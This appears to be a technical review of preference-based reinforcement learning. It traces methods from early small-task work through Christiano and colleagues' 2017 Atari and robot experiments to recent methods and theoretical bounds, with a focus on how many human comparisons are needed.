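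The linear programme sometimes fails to satisfy one preference when this allows larger margins on others. In the cup example, the expert preferred B to A, B to C, and A to C. The weights (−0.5, −1) satisfy all three preferences, with margins of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, but the linear programme returns (−1, −1), which gives margins of 0, 2 and 2, so A and B tie. The linear programme still performed well in most of the tests.

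The program improves the policy using all its old runs. Each recorded step contains a state s, the action a taken there, and the resulting state s′. When the weights change, the program recalculates the utility of every recorded state. It then finds the action the current policy would take in s′ and uses this to estimate the long-term value Q(s, a) of each recorded action.

Early estimates of Q are unreliable, so the program limits how far each new policy can move from the old one. It multiplies the probability of an action by

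exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / η],

where V(s) is a baseline for the state and η follows from the limit. If η is 1, an action whose value is 1 above the baseline becomes 2.7 times as likely, and one whose value is 1 below it becomes about a third as likely, before the program rescales the probabilities. The policy therefore keeps trying alternatives, which also provides varied runs for the expert to compare.

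| Task | Utility features | Steps per run | Runs | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 400 | 50 | 250 | About 25 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 700 | 60 | 400 | About 40 |
| Acrobot | 300 | Up to 500 | 150 | About 15 |

The method learned a useful policy from about 40 answers, although determining 700 independent weights to one part in ten would take at least 2,300 by the count in the previous section. On the acrobot task, it took a median of 211 steps to reach the goal, compared with 385 for *EPMC* under the same conditions. It also did better than Programming by Feedback on the 25-cell grid.

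Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann conclude that deliberately exploring uncertain behaviour may be unnecessary if the policy changes gradually. However, their tasks had only a few inputs, and a program answered every question without mistakes. For the acrobot, they ensured that every trial included an informative comparison within the first three rounds, because random runs rarely reached the goal. Their method removed the need for a model while requiring almost no extra answers, but they did not test whether a few dozen answers would be enough for a larger task.

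### Comparing snippets while the policy learns

Christiano and colleagues took on larger tasks in 2017: simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari video games played from the screen image. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

- A policy practises and improves according to the current estimate of the reward.
- The program picks pairs of snippets, each one to two seconds long, from these practice runs and shows them to a person.
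- A neural network learns from the answers to predict a reward for each step.

The person can prefer either snippet, call them equally good, or say she can't compare them. The program discards this last kind of answer.

The program predicts an answer by adding up the network's rewards over each snippet and using the difference between the two sums as the margin in the logistic noise model. This gives the probability P that the person prefers the first snippet. Training adjusts the network to make the observed answers more probable. If the network gave the person's choice a probability of 0.73, training pushes the reward of every step in the preferred snippet up with a strength of 0.27, and the reward of every step in the other snippet down with the same strength. Because one answer pushes all the steps in a snippet equally, it takes many answers to learn which steps mattered.

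The program also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, whatever they see. The probability of any answer is then 0.9P + 0.05. This never falls below 5%, so a single answer can make one reward at most 19 times as probable as another.

To choose questions, the program trains three networks on different random samples of the answers. It draws ten times as many pairs of snippets as it needs and keeps those on which the networks' predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation and would have preferred to select questions by the expected value of the answer, as APRIL did, but left this to future work.

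Deep reinforcement learning trains the policy, a neural network with several layers, by adjusting its parameters using the estimated effect of each action instead of trying random changes. The group used existing algorithms and changed almost none of their settings.

### Robots, video games and backflips

On eight simulated robot tasks, the program nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 comparisons. With 1,400 simulated answers, it did slightly better than that baseline on average, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for steps that usually lead to success.

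People's answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On one task, however, a four-legged robot called Ant learned better from people's answers than from simulated ones. The instructions had asked people to prefer robots that stood upright, and this preference guided learning better than the bonus for standing in the original reward.

The games were harder. With simulated answers, the program matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons. It eventually came close on Seaquest and Qbert, but never matched it on Space Invaders and Breakout. People gave 5,500 answers per game. On most games, their answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. On Qbert, the program trained on people's answers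 failed to pass the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

The group also taught behaviours that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, and a program learned to drive level with other cars in the game Enduro from about 1,300 comparisons.

Most of the people in the main experiments were paid contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked, a much harder test than most early methods had faced. But each task had only one run with human answers, and members of the research group supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks and for the new behaviours. The contractors also followed detailed rules. For the one-legged robot, for example, they had to prefer movement to the right and use height to break ties. The experiments show that people can apply a given criterion to thousands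 of snippets, but provide less evidence about learning someone's own taste.

Each answer took three to five seconds on average, so 700 answers took between 35 minutes and an hour. In Programming by Feedback, a person could have needed as long to give 15 answers, because they were about complete bicycle rides lasting several minutes each. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time.

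### What they kept and what they replaced

Christiano and colleagues write that they follow the same basic approach as APRIL and Programming by Feedback, and that their way of asking questions closely follows Wilson's. The table shows how much they changed within that approach.

| Part of the method | 2011 to 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What the program learns | A utility, or a policy in Wilson's method | A utility, used as a reward for each step |
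| Behaviour shown | Whole trajectories, or Wilson's snippets | Snippets from practice runs |
| Description of behaviour | Clusters or hand-made features | Features learned by a network |
| Mistakes by the expert | No formula, or a normal or ridge model | Logistic model with 10% random answers |
| Choice of question | Mostly a search for a useful new trajectory | Disagreement among three networks |
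| Policy improvement | Mostly policy search or planning | Deep reinforcement learning |
| Answers | Usually a few dozen at most | 700 to 5,500 |

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes the earlier work by Akrour's group as limited to small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, where the reward is a weighted sum of hand-coded features. The term "hand-coded" fits Programming by Feedback better than APRIL, whose features came from automatically built clusters.

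Researchers later used the same comparison model at a much larger scale to train language models.

### Which change made the difference

Christiano and colleagues introduced more answers, learned features and stronger policy optimisation at the same time, and each could have made the larger tasks possible. They also used simulated answers to run ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a method.

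| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Choosing questions at random | Better than active selection on some tasks |
| Asking all questions before training | Much worse, sometimes with bizarre behaviour |
| Comparing single moments instead of snippets, robots only | Far more comparisons needed for the same result |
| Learning from each snippet's true total reward instead of comparisons | Much worse on the robot tasks, mixed on Atari |

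None of these ablations isolates any of the three candidate causes, though some offer indirect evidence. Asking all the questions at the start failed, which helps explain why the program needed so many answers. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that none of the earlier snippets showed, and the network has to extrapolate their reward. In Pong, a program that received all its answers at the start sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on forever. Some of the 700 or 5,500 answers were therefore needed because the policy kept changing, even if the person's wishes were simple.

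The group tested 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated answers on the robot tasks, but not 30, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a few dozen well-chosen answers would have been enough with the same networks and reinforcement learning.

The robot tasks probably did not require learned features. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that all the true rewards in these tasks were quadratic functions of the inputs, and that a simpler model would have been enough. For a robot with 20 inputs, such a function has 230 coefficients, excluding the constant. The count in the previous section implies that determining them would take at least about 760 answers, close to the number the group used. Their network would have had more than 5,000 parameters for such a robot, so parameter count is a poor guide to how many answers a network needs.

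The case for learned features is much stronger for Atari. The reward network received four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, far too many for APRIL's clusters. However, the experiments didn't include a reward based on hand-made features, such as the positions of the ball and paddle in Breakout.

Training with the true reward gives some indirect evidence about policy optimisation. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the same reinforcement learning algorithm did better with the true reward than with the learned one, so the human answers or the reward network must have limited its performance. On Enduro, the limit was exploration. The algorithm struggled even with the true reward because it rarely passed another car by chance. It did better when trained on human answers, because people rewarded any progress towards passing.

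Nobody repeated the experiments with the policy search that APRIL used. That search changes a policy's parameters at random, and it would almost certainly have failed on Atari, where a policy has far too many parameters, but this is an inference from how the algorithms work. Stronger optimisation also required long training. Each Atari run took 50 million steps, or about 39 days of play at the game's 15 steps per second. The program no longer needed a simulator that could start in any state, but it still needed a fast one.

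Stronger policy optimisation therefore seems necessary for both kinds of task, and learned features seem necessary for playing from images. The number of answers is the least certain of the three causes, and it has changed the most in later work.

### Is 500 answers too many?

Akrour (2024), who helped start the field, says in the talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* that current deep methods need an unrealistic number of answers, 500 or more. The early methods that chose their questions actively needed far fewer. His own project concerns advice on watering and fertilising crops, where farmers may want different compromises. Contractors can split 5,500 questions about Pong among themselves, but if several farmers split the questions, the program doesn't learn what any one of them wants.

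Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were similar, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of answers further. This makes sense if anyone can answer, but the price of labour matters less when only one person knows the right answer.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel's PEBBLE (2021) reduced the waste in deep methods. Abdelkareem and colleagues explain that it recalculates the reward of every recorded step whenever the network changes, much as Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann had recalculated their utility. The robot also explores by itself before the first question, so the first snippets differ more from one another.

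PEBBLE still has trouble learning from few answers. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers gave 400 answers about a robot arm opening a window, and PEBBLE struggled to learn the task. Another program, which used the answers to correct a rough reward written by the designer, learned faster and succeeded more often. PEBBLE's difficulty supports Akrour's estimate, but the other program's results show that a robot can learn from few answers when someone can write an approximate reward.

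Other methods need fewer comparisons because they learn from recorded behaviour. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used 60 comparisons for each of 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots and a hand twirling a pen. Policies trained on the resulting rewards performed as well as, or slightly worse than, policies trained on the true reward.

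Their method keeps track of uncertainty in a neural network without the cost of doing so for every parameter. It assumes that useful networks lie near a smaller space,

θ = Az + θ₀,

where θ contains all the network's parameters, θ₀ is a starting point, A is a fixed matrix and z contains only 200 numbers. A standard method called an extended Kalman filter updates the estimate of z and its uncertainty after each answer. For a network with 5,000 parameters, the program would otherwise need a table of 25 million entries to record how their uncertainties are related. For z, it needs 40,000.

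The program can then draw many plausible networks and choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the right network were known. Suppose two equally likely networks give an answer probabilities of 95% and 5%. Their average is 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty, but each network alone has only 0.29 bits, so the expected gain is 0.71 bits. If both networks predict 50%, the answer is just as uncertain, but the expected gain is zero because the answer would not help distinguish between them.

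Zhou and Biyik tested this rule with five ways of representing uncertainty, and it did at least as well as random questions with all five. Choosing questions by disagreement and choosing them by uncertainty about the answer each did worse than random with at least one. This suggests that the weak results of active selection in 2017 were partly due to the selection rule used then.

Driss and colleagues blame the way deep methods represent uncertainty. They trained several policies on separate reward networks, which should have produced varied behaviour, but the networks soon became very similar. This approach did no better than QPA, a leading method that uses a single reward network and selects random pairs from recent runs for comparison. When they instead gave their policies a bonus for behaving differently, the policies learned better from few answers. On a two-dimensional navigation task,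 the average return after four answers was −211, against −406 for QPA. After ten answers, QPA was slightly ahead, and the results varied widely over five repetitions.

These small numbers of answers don't refute Akrour's complaint, since the navigation tasks were about as small as the early ones. For some tasks, Zhou and Biyik's program could learn from recordings that already contained good behaviour, and all five of their methods led to similar policies even though some predicted the answers better than others. Still, 60 answers for a neural network reward is far fewer than 700. If recordings make such a difference, many of the answers in 2017 may have gone into guiding a policy that began with random movements.

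### How often people give the answers

Most recent methods still learn from simulated experts. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that most preference-based work in robotics takes its answers from a reward function because human answers are expensive. The two smallest budgets above, Driss's and Zhou and Biyik's, were for simulated answers. Zhou and Biyik also tried crowdsourced answers, but none of their five methods predicted these well, which they attribute to differences between people's preferences.

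The studies with people often use few questions and simple utilities. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants answered six questions per task. The utility for a robot moving over a table had four features: path length and the numbers of path points above fruit, above accessories and above electronics. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants answered ten questions in each of two coffee-serving tasks, after the program had received three examples of good behaviour. In one task, those examples did not settle how much weight the robot should give to a laptop. Both studies resemble the robot-arm work of 2013 more than the Atari experiments.

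*OPRIDE* (2026) is closer to the Atari experiments, since its program learned the games from images and human answers. Fifteen evaluators each made 50 comparisons per game, or 750 in total if the program combines them. The method learns from recorded play, so it doesn't have to explore the game from scratch. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave feedback while a program was acting, and the researchers compared learning from all 50 with learning from the best 15.

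One person can now teach a robot with a handful of comparisons if the features are already available, and a group can teach a program to play from images with several hundred. There is much less evidence that one person can teach a large task from scratch with a few dozen comparisons, which was the original aim.

### What theory says about the number of answers

Novoseller, Sui and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believe is the first regret guarantee for the field. Their program keeps one posterior over the transition probabilities and another over the rewards. For each comparison, it draws two independent samples from both posteriors, calculates the best policy for each sample, runs the two policies, and asks which run was better. The two policies tend to differ while the posteriors are wide, so the program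 explores, and both approach the optimal policy as the posteriors narrow.

The guarantee is that the average regret eventually shrinks towards zero. It requires a finite number of states and actions, a utility that adds up over steps, and an expert who follows the logistic model. The result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens after a very large number of questions, so it can't be used to predict how good the policy will be after 50 answers.

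Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a later algorithm, PEPS, with a bound for a finite number of answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number needed to get within ε of the best return is proportional to

h|S|²|A| / ε²,

where h is the length of a run, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For a grid with 25 cells, five actions and runs of ten steps, an ε of 1 gives 31,250. Programming by Feedback needed about 30 answers on a grid of that size. The bound covers the worst case, so the gap is no contradiction, but it shows how little such a formula helps someone planning an experiment. For a robot arm with ten million states, |S|² alone is 10¹⁴.

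Another bound in the same review depends on the number of features instead. If the utility is a weighted sum of d features and the program knows the transition probabilities, the average regret after N rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to d/√N. Doubling the number of features therefore requires four times as many rounds for the same guarantee. This gives some theoretical support to the early preference for a few good features.

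*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: Randomized Exploration Meets Experimental Design* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) extends the guarantees to general decision processes, bounding both the regret during learning and the quality of the final policy. A second version of the algorithm selects questions in batches, so several people can answer at the same time. The proofs assume that the program has a routine that solves the ordinary reinforcement learning problem for any given reward. They therefore don't account for the practice needed to find the policy, which was 50 million steps for each of the Atari games in 2017.
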